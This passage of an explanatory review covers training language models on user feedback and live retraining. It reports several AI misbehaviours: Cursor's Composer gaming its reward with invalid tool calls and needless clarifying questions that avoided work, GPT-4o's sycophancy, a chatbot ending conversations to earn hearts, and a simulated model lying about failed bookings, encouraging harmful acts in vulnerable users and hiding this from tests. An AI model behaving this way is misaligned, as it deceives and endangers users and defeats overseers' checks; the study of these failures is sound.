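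Running more attempts from the same point helps less than one might expect, because they share the same earlier mistakes. If their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then W attempts are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In Emadi's tests on GSM8K, ρ was about 0.49, so eight attempts were worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts could be worth much more than two.

The theory gives a reason to check long tasks at intervals, but not a precise schedule for language models. Developers would first have to estimate η for their own task, and it may vary from step to step. Emadi's tests with language models were small, and one used just 50 reasoning chains. R1 learned to produce long reasoning from outcome rewards without a process reward model. This is consistent with the formula, which concerns how hard it is to evaluate a particular early step. A policy can still improve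 by learning to notice and repair its mistakes, and the exact step where they occurred then matters less.

### When step-level feedback has improved reliability

Step scores have improved results most dependably when used after the policy has finished writing. A system can use them to pick the best solution and to withhold an answer when even that solution scores poorly. When Uesato and colleagues had their system decline the 30% of questions it was least confident about, the error rate on the questions it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Someone still has to deal with the declined questions, but the scores can be used to identify them.

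A judge that gets better at finding errors may not get much better at choosing solutions if it already recognises correct answers well. TIPS raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score by about 25 points. But when Fan and colleagues had the judge pick one of eight solutions to each problem, average accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Majority voting scored 67.8%, and a perfect judge would have scored 78.1%.

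Step-level feedback also works best when mistakes are visible in individual steps and determine the result, as is usually the case in mathematics. When a model searches the web or uses software, it may fail because it never looked for vital information, and then no single step is clearly wrong. On a benchmark of such tasks, TIPS increased the share of first errors that judges located by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but the best judge still found only 49.1%.

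The experiments support using step scores in training mainly as a supplement to a check that the policy cannot satisfy with plausible wording. VeriGate used a known answer as that check, but open-ended tasks don't have one. Developers could instead keep retraining the step judge on the policy's new outputs, but there is little evidence yet on how well this works. Uesato and colleagues found in preliminary tests that retraining the reward model made no significant difference for policies that began with worked solutions. But they trained for only five rounds, on problems where sound steps and right answers nearly always occur together.

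## Turning users' reactions into training signals

Open-ended tasks have no known answer to check a model's work against, but users often show whether the work was good by rating it, complaining about it, editing it or asking again. Developers can collect these reactions cheaply. The reactions also come from people who need the answer, whereas hired labellers usually judge answers to other people's questions. But a user's reaction is harder to interpret than a labeller's choice between two outputs.

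The tenant with the twelve-page lease now wants a summary of under 100 words. The model writes 160 words, including two sentences on parking, and leaves out the landlord's notice clause. The tenant replies that the summary is too long and omits the notice clause, then asks for bullet points and an email to the landlord. This message contains two corrections, a preference and a new task, and the methods below use it in different ways.

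### What each reaction can show

| Reaction | What it can show | What it leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether the user was satisfied | What was wrong, and whether the user was rating the answer or the whole product |
| Rephrased or repeated request | The answer missed something | Whether the model failed or the first request was vague |
| Complaint or correction | What was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | Whether other users would want the same change |
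| Thanks | The user got what they wanted | Whether the answer was true or safe |
| Edit | The text or code the user kept | Whether each change fixed an error, suited a personal taste or was a stopgap |
| Silence | Very little | Whether the user left satisfied or gave up |

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public log of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in a conversation. In another 27%, the user tried again and gave some feedback. About 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and only 1% expressed satisfaction.

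The count depends heavily on what qualifies as feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every turn of 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in about nine-tenths of the follow-up messages, compared with 45% in the GPT-4o count. Liu's team treated a rephrased request as negative feedback, while Jin's team counted a substantial rewording as a new request, which probably explains part of the gap. Automatic detection also makes many mistakes. On the fully hand-labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

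Models fix more errors when users' reactions are specific. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good answers and had models revise them. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors with no feedback and 60% when a simulated user said only that the answer was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs-down conveys. It fixed 66% when the user described the problem and 81% when the user explained the solution.

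Praise from users can be a misleading training signal. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a site where people compare models, Liu and colleagues found that many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get harmful content, and the users were praising the model for complying. Training that rewards every praised answer would therefore also reward compliance with harmful requests.

### Rewriting the failed answer

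Chatbots were learning from their users before today's assistants existed. The self-feeding chatbot of 2019 estimated its conversation partner's satisfaction. It learned to imitate the partner's replies when the conversation seemed to be going well, and asked for feedback when it seemed to have made a mistake. Meta's BlenderBot 3, opened to the public in 2022, collected ratings and written comments for later training. More recent methods rely on capable models, which can usually understand a complaint and act on it immediately.

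Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). Its first version works as follows:

1. A language model finds messages in which the user tries again with feedback.
2. The policy rewrites the failed answer in light of the user's message. For the tenant, it might write 90 words in bullet points, including the notice clause.
3. A reward model scores both answers. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and filter out other low-quality pairs.
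4. DPO trains the policy to favour the rewrite over the original.

Each pair comes with a persona, which is a summary of the user's preferences that a model writes from past conversations. The tenant's persona might mention short, bulleted answers. Training then increases

β · [ log( π(rewrite) / π₀(rewrite) ) − log( π(original) / π₀(original) ) ]

where π₀ is again the frozen starting model and every probability is conditional on both the conversation and the persona. The persona gives the policy a way to learn that this tenant likes bullet points without concluding that everyone does.

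The second version handles requests that drew no useful reply from the user. The policy generates 64 answers, a reward model given the user's persona scores them, and DPO trains the policy on the best and worst. If the tenant later asks one question and leaves, the reward model can still score short answers higher, because it uses the persona to predict what the tenant would have thought.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WildChat conversations from 1,268 users. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they had Llama write replacements to fit around the users' messages. Llama therefore learned to correct these replacements from complaints that users had made about ChatGPT's answers. For the first column of results below, OpenAI's o3 model read a user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original.

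| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the user's reply | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Best and worst of 64, general reward model | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Best and worst of 64, reward model given the persona | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement occurred even without the user's reply. The reply added 5.7 percentage points on users' own conversations but only half a point on AlpacaEval 2. This makes sense if replies mainly show what particular users want, since AlpacaEval 2 doesn't involve a particular user. In a small study, ten people each compared 50 answers, and they preferred the model trained on guided rewrites to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

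The method also relies on a conventional reward model, trained on other people's preferences, which in effect selects the user corrections to learn from. Without this filtering, guided rewrites raised the o3 judge's score by only 2.5 points.

For reasoning, the researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions from PRM800K and simulated users who pointed out a faulty step without correcting it. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%.

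### Learning from hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the rewrite. They show the model the user's reply alongside the original request and measure how this changes the probability of each fragment of the answer the model has already given. The change becomes that fragment's advantage:

advantage of fragment i = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ]

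Here x is the conversation up to the request, o is the user's reply, yᵢ is the fragment and y₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the answer before it. The model given the reply acts as a teacher for the model without it, so the researchers call this self-distillation.

In the tenant's case, the fragment that begins the first sentence about parking might have a probability of 0.30 without the reply and 0.06 with it. Its advantage is log(0.06/0.30), or about −1.6, so training makes it much less likely. A fragment stating the rent might go from 0.50 to 0.55, for an advantage of about +0.1. Because the model left out the notice clause, training has no fragments of it to reward. The clause becomes more likely only as the words the model wrote in its place lose probability.

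The prompt tells the model that the user's reply is a future message and that it should use the message to guide its answer. This instruction is essential because a model that treated a complaint as evidence about what it had written would assign a higher probability to a faulty answer, since faulty answers attract complaints. Luo and colleagues' method deliberately trains the model to make that association, whereas self-distillation needs the model to treat the complaint as advice.

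Kleine Buening's team trained four models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on all five of their main measures. For example, its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. When trained on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, it gained about half as much on these two benchmarks. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the log cut its AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 18.9%, so the gains didn't come from copying.

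The log contained answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the models in training. To test learning from a model's own conversations, the researchers simulated a user who preferred casual, concise answers. Qwen3-4B's answers were judged better than the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, Qwen3-4B soon adapted. The same language model played the user and judged the answers, so the results show fast adaptation to that model's interpretation of the user's preferences.

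Replies on unrelated subjects produced advantages close to zero, so the tenant's request for an email would have little effect by itself. The request for bullet points is harder to handle because the method has no rule for deciding whether it applies to this tenant or to every summary. The method also can't distinguish a well-meant reply from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

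### Choosing an update for each part of a reply

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, address the first of these problems with a method called SLIFT. The model splits a reply into separate points and compares each with the original request. It then assigns each point one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning | In the tenant's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | Every good answer to the request must satisfy it | Stay under 100 words, include the notice clause |
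| Spec | Compatible with the request, but optional | Use bullet points |
| Null | No reliable guidance for the original request | Write an email |

Two adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to a frozen model, learn from these points. The first changes the model's default behaviour and trains only on Fix points, by minimising

KL(G ‖ H) + λ · KL(G ‖ B)

averaged over the fragments of the logged answer. G is the adapted model's distribution for the next fragment, H is the original model's after reading the Fix points, and B is the original model's without them. The first term is self-distillation. The second is the familiar KL penalty, weighted by λ.

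The second adapter learns from Spec points. It reads the request and the first adapter's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or writes a short instruction for revising it. For example, it might give an instruction to use bullet points in a later lease summary, but it should learn to leave a condolence letter unchanged.

In WildFB, a set of feedback from real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19% of the points Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. By this count, when a method learns from whole replies, about four-fifths of the points it learns from are Spec or Null, which shouldn't change the default.

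The main comparison used MemoryBench, where a language model simulates the users. SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole replies raised it to 49.6. For Ministral3-14B, SLIFT raised the score from 49.8 to 53.2, while self-distillation on whole replies lowered it to 48.7. Systems that stored past conversations in memory instead of training on them also scored lower than SLIFT. When Li and colleagues sent both Fix and Spec points to the first adapter, Ministral3-14B's score dropped to 51.1. Training the second adapter without examples of leaving an answer unchanged cut the IFEval score from 69.7% to 57.6%, presumably because the adapter kept revising answers that already met the instructions.

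Training on real feedback from WildFB helped less than training on simulated feedback. Ministral3-14B gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2, and its score on a test of knowledge barely moved. The lower quality of the real feedback is a likely reason. Another language model rated the feedback as relevant, specific and possible to act on in 97.0% of the simulated tasks, compared with 50.4% of the real ones. Results with simulated users probably overstate how much models can learn from real replies.

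The model also has to sort the points correctly without help. If it left out the notice clause because it failed to recognize the clause's importance, it may well label the clause optional.

### Lessons drawn from many conversations

The methods so far apply a reply to the answer that prompted it. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, have the model extract general lessons instead. After reading the tenant's conversation and others like it, the model might write that a contract summary should list every clause that lets either side end the agreement. Each round has three steps:

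1. The model reads transcripts one after another and adds new lessons to a growing list.
2. A frozen copy of the model, given the list, acts as the teacher. The model in training answers without the list and learns to match the teacher's probabilities.
3. The updated model goes back into use and produces the transcripts for the next round.

The second step minimises

average over fragments of KL( π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π₀(· | e, x, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

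where e is the list of lessons and π₀ is the frozen copy. It resembles self-distillation from user replies, except that e can come from other conversations and the model practises on answers it has just written.

The experiments involved no human users. The models played two simple grid games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without being given the rules, and received a text description of the result of each move. In Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 7.5% of the puzzles at first. Training on raw transcripts raised this only to 7.8%, while training on extracted lessons raised it to 21.4%. Lessons worked best when they came from the model's own play. In Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B reached 31.1% with its own lessons and 22.7% with lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B.

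Further rounds brought further gains, so this is an ongoing feedback loop. A game's report that a move hit a wall is always true and relevant. But a tenant's complaint may be false or irrelevant, and learning the wrong lesson from it could affect many later answers.

### Learning from what users keep

If the tenant had corrected the summary by hand, the finished text would have shown exactly what the model should have written. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, apply this idea to code completion at Tencent, where a model suggests code at the programmer's cursor. Their pipeline, also called Echo, works as follows:

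1. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor.
2. It watches the gap between these two blocks until the programmer moves to another file or changes either block.
3. It takes the code now in the gap as the answer the programmer wanted.
4. A second language model cuts this down to the part that would have been useful as a single suggestion.
5. Automated checks remove faulty code, passwords and doubtful cases, and the model trains to produce what remains.

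Sometimes the model should suggest nothing, so the team included about one example with no suggestion for every ten with one. A higher share made the model withhold suggestions too often.

The product had more than 10,000 daily users, who each triggered an average of 273 requests a day. The main training set held 50,000 examples, equivalent to less than 2% of one day's requests. Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and from 25.0% to 37.6% among users outside the company.

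These are the strongest figures from real use among the methods here, but the share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Fewer or shorter suggestions could explain this, and the training did teach the model when to stay silent. The team also kept revising the pipeline, so the monthly figures don't isolate the value of the edits. Dong, Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick workaround rather than a good solution.

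### Fixed logs and running loops

| Method | Results from a fixed log | Results from a running loop |
|---|---|---|
| RLHI | All, with simulated users for the reasoning test | None |
| Self-distillation from replies | Benchmark gains | Adaptation to simulated users |
| SLIFT | MemoryBench and WildFB | Two rounds with simulated users |
| Online Experiential Learning | None | Repeated rounds in two games, without users |
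| Echo | A fixed set of 50,000 examples from a live product | Five months of live measurements, but not steady retraining on new edits |

None of these experiments repeatedly trained a model on real people's reactions to its own latest answers, though production systems such as Cursor's have. Training on a fixed log avoids the risk that users and the model will push each other in a bad direction, but it therefore can't show whether they would. As with any fixed feedback, the complaints in the log also become less relevant as the model changes.

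### How much of the feedback is noise

The 2025 study by Liu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence against training on users' replies. They took requests whose original answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, either from scratch or after being shown the failed answer and the complaint. They then trained smaller models on 20,000 conversations with the new answers. The results below are for Vicuna-7B and WildChat. MT-Bench consists of 80 short test questions, while WildBench uses longer requests from real users.

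| Training answers | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| Answers to the same requests, guided by the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Training on users' complaints gave the best result on short questions and the worst on long ones. With Mistral-7B, the WildBench score was 51.7 without the complaints and 31.8 with them. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes instead of following the request closely. SLIFT's labels are consistent with this, since most of what users ask for in their replies is optional or irrelevant to the original request.

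Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are part of the problem. Gemini-3-Flash's revisions resolved 89% of users' complaints from real conversations when the model could read the complaints and 70% when it couldn't. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%. A stronger Gemini model then judged the pairs in which only the revision guided by feedback had resolved the complaint. It preferred that revision in 34% of the Gemini-3-Flash cases and 54% of the Qwen3-8B cases.

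Models also seem to have trouble noticing errors they can't fix alone. When judging planted errors, Gemini-3-Flash chose the corrected answer 88% of the time for errors it could have fixed itself, but 72% of the time for errors it would have needed feedback to fix. RLHI's filter relies on a reward model, so it may discard corrections that only a user could have supplied.

The evidence is much firmer for planted errors than for real complaints. A language model judged whether each revision had resolved the issue, and the researchers measured its agreement with a person using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Kappa was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations. The tests covered revising answers but not training on the revisions. Before the tests, the researchers removed about half of the feedback because it wouldn't apply to everyone asking the same question.

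Together, the two studies suggest that a user's complaint usually reflects what that user wants but poorly predicts what other users want.

### Who gives feedback

Training on reactions gives more weight to users who react. Suppose 1,000 users receive an answer and 800 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the others click a rating button, the developer gets 16 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 44% instead of 80%. Developers can correct for this only if they know how often each group responds.

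The public logs have their own biases. WildChat's users shared their conversations in exchange for free access, and LMSYS-Chat-1M's users came to compare models. Jin and colleagues also kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, which excludes people who ask one question and leave. Variety among users matters, because training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. Among 5,000 WildChat users, about half preferred full answers and 36% preferred concise ones, so any single default will suit many people badly.

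The design of the feedback tool affects what people report. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) surveyed ChatGPT users and found that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage simple, frequent comments about performance. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) was a study with the online marketplace eBay. The researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features, had 24 eBay employees assess some of the products' feedback tools, and tested a prototype with 13 eBay users.

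Eight of the 40 products had no way to give feedback on the AI feature. The others almost always collected feedback on bad answers but much less often on good ones. Some accepted feedback on the website but not in the mobile app. Many forms had no option for reporting bias, harm or offensive content, or put it where users were unlikely to look. A developer who sees few reports of harm from such a form can't conclude that harm is rare.

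Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons were the most familiar and popular way to give feedback, and all 13 users noticed them when they appeared below the answer. But users disagreed about whether they were rating that answer or the whole feature. Users who had to report a serious problem sometimes ignored the buttons and searched the menus for another way to do it. The worst failures may therefore be recorded in a different database from the ratings used for training, or not recorded at all.

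Frik and colleagues' prototype followed a thumbs vote with eight preset reasons and a text box. Most users liked having both, since the presets were quick and the text allowed detail. But most either thought they could choose only one reason or weren't sure, and some thought the text box, labelled for "other feedback", wasn't for explaining the reason they had just picked. Either misunderstanding would remove the detail that makes a complaint useful for training. The study tested whether people could use the tool, but not whether training on its data would improve a model. Its 13 users were all eBay customers aged 36 to 70.

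## Retraining on live use: gains and failures

Cursor's retraining on its users' reactions began with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the idea with a simple reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the programmer will accept with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

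0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward on average by showing a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. As with Echo, the acceptance rate alone would make the change look bigger. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and that programmers accepted and kept 20% more characters, which a model can't achieve by making fewer suggestions.

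### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a similar loop for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands across a whole project. Cursor calls it real-time RL. Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version, over billions of text fragments.
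2. A data pipeline turns these responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's parameters.
4. The updated model goes through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the model and begins collecting responses to it.

The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. The rewards are still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of responses to make progress.

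Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the company is reporting on its own product. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test, or margins of error.

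Composer also learned two forms of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the structured commands a model writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write an invalid call when it was likely to fail. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a discarded example contributes 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call also scores −1, a real attempt is the better choice.

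The other exploit was to ask needless clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it put off risky edits by asking about them. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking a worse choice than editing. While monitoring Composer, the team noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stop the decline.

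Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but its suggestions interrupt people as they type, so showing none is often right. When someone has asked an agent to change some code, a zero lets the agent avoid hard tasks without a penalty. The main A/B measures could easily fail to show this, because a larger share of a model's edits will stay in the code if it makes only safe ones, and a user who receives a reasonable-looking question has little reason to complain.

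Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to detect, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done. This check works only if users can see the failure.

In later accounts, Cursor describes live retraining as having a supporting role. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast recorded after the release of Composer 2, Cursor's Federico Cassano calls live retraining "pretty inefficient". In a simulation, methods such as GRPO can use 16 or 128 attempts at one task, but a live user provides only one. Processors sit idle for long periods, and a bad update reaches paying customers. The model also has to be good before live retraining can start, since people won't use a bad one long enough to give feedback.

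*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in simulated coding sessions. This training needed monitoring because the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments and sometimes ignored every tool except the terminal. Cursor has since trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, using trillions of fragments of Cursor's usage data.

Frequent updates have also helped outside programming. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests search queries on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, daily reinforcement learning updates raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. Because clicks also supplied the reward, the test shows that the daily updates improved what they were trained to improve, but not that shoppers found better products. Orders rose by about 10% in a separate thirty-day test, but that test compared the whole system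 with its predecessor and didn't isolate the effect of the daily updates.

### Learning from "love" reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, based a reward on the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose the heart partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. This link was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs up.

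Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict whether a message would receive a heart. They then tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual rate of hearts. They therefore recommend using the score to help decide whether to release a model, alongside separate checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. However, none of those ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a model is trained to maximize it.

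Next, the team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and only the weight on hearts changed:

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the live test | Messages containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

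Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. A 28% increase is small in absolute terms, at about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The 95% interval for the moderate version runs from an increase of less than 1% to about 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may send many.

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Of the two versions trained on hearts, the aggressive one learned to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times, it wrote a new farewell each time. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

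The farewells can explain only a little of the gain. If each extra farewell also doubled the chance of a heart, raising the share of farewells from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%, but hearts increased by 28%. Most of the rest probably came from a change in tone. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship.

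A warmer tone is harder to assess than a repeated word, because some people may prefer it. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave justified refusals low scores. Safety scores fell in both trained versions. The live test counted hearts, which were also what the reward model predicted, so it couldn't show whether the chatbot served people better.

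### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI added a similar signal to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should have been candid. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

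The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different way of using ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8. With weights of 0.7 on the main reward and 0.3 on ratings, the candid answer still scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. Now suppose another change raises the main reward's score for flattery to 0.7. Without the ratings reward, the candid answer scores higher, 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.73 to 0.71.

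OpenAI's pre-release tests mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought its behaviour was slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

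The A/B tests relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped train the update, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would be expected to do well in them. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy is unknown.

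OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers before some launches, and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to treating deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good.

Another production team decided against using such signals as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes repeated retraining of a conversational model with, among other things, predictors of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up. The predictors agreed well with the team's ordinary reward model when comparing versions, but they had faults that a policy could exploit:

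- Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions.
- Thumbs up tend to come at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries are common, so the predictor rewarded flattery.
- Romantic role play and image generation attract different proportions of positive ratings, so the predictor could score the type of request instead of the answer.
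- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affected the score for the latest reply.

After a failed experiment, the team kept the predictors only as extra scores for ranking sampled answers. This still lets users' reactions influence which answers the model learns from, but puts less direct pressure on the model to exploit the predictors' mistakes.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that rewards from users could teach a model behaviour worse than flattery. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each conversation, not a comparison between two.

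In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful gave good ratings when the model encouraged them. Within a few rounds of retraining, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence, although it had started with safety training.

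Real users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers reduced those who did to 2% of the population. Background descriptions suggested which users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage the 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

Suppose encouragement earns +1 from susceptible users and −1 from everyone else, while candid advice earns −1 from susceptible users and +1 from everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is always candid averages 0.96, and a model that encourages only the susceptible users averages 1. Targeting gains only 0.04, but training can still produce it if the conversation reveals which users are susceptible.

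Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the behaviour. They first added ordinary safety data, up to 75% of each training set. This hardly reduced the harmful advice, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could make a harmful model look safe. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the trained model replaced its lies about successful bookings with subtler attempts to talk users out of booking.

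Public tests mostly failed to detect the problem even before the safety data was added. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores matched the original's. Reading the model's written reasoning did little to reveal the problem either, because the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

All the users were simulated, and real people may not rate conversations this way. Williams and colleagues reply that models could learn the harmful behaviour even if only a small minority of users rated this way. They also trained Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters and again found a large increase in harmful behaviour.

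A model can target people only if it can tell them apart. If it couldn't identify the susceptible users in the example above, it would get more reward by being candid with everyone than by encouraging everyone, unless most users were susceptible. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) studies emotional conversations with a mixed population of users and a reward for satisfying them. It separates two possible changes in the model: becoming worse at recognising when a user is at fault, and endorsing people more readily. It finds that the model endorses everyone more readily, including people who weren't looking for approval. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be warm makes them agree with more false claims in emotional conversations. The friendlier tone of Meta's trained versions is therefore a reason to retest their accuracy.

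### Small models retrained every night

Companies rarely publish what happens when they retrain a live product over months. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with 127 simulated runs, or "lives", of up to a year. Each day, a small Qwen3 model attempted 30 tasks, and a judge decided which attempts it should learn from. Each night, training updated a small adapter on the chosen attempts, which Kongsilp calls lessons, and on recent earlier lessons. The updated model then attempted the next day's tasks.

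Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request. Kongsilp scored the model from 0 to 100 on purchases it never trained on and compared five judges:

| Judge | What it goes by | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own record of how well the purchase fits | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
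| Self | The model's review of its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| Self with user | The same review, plus the user's words | 23 |
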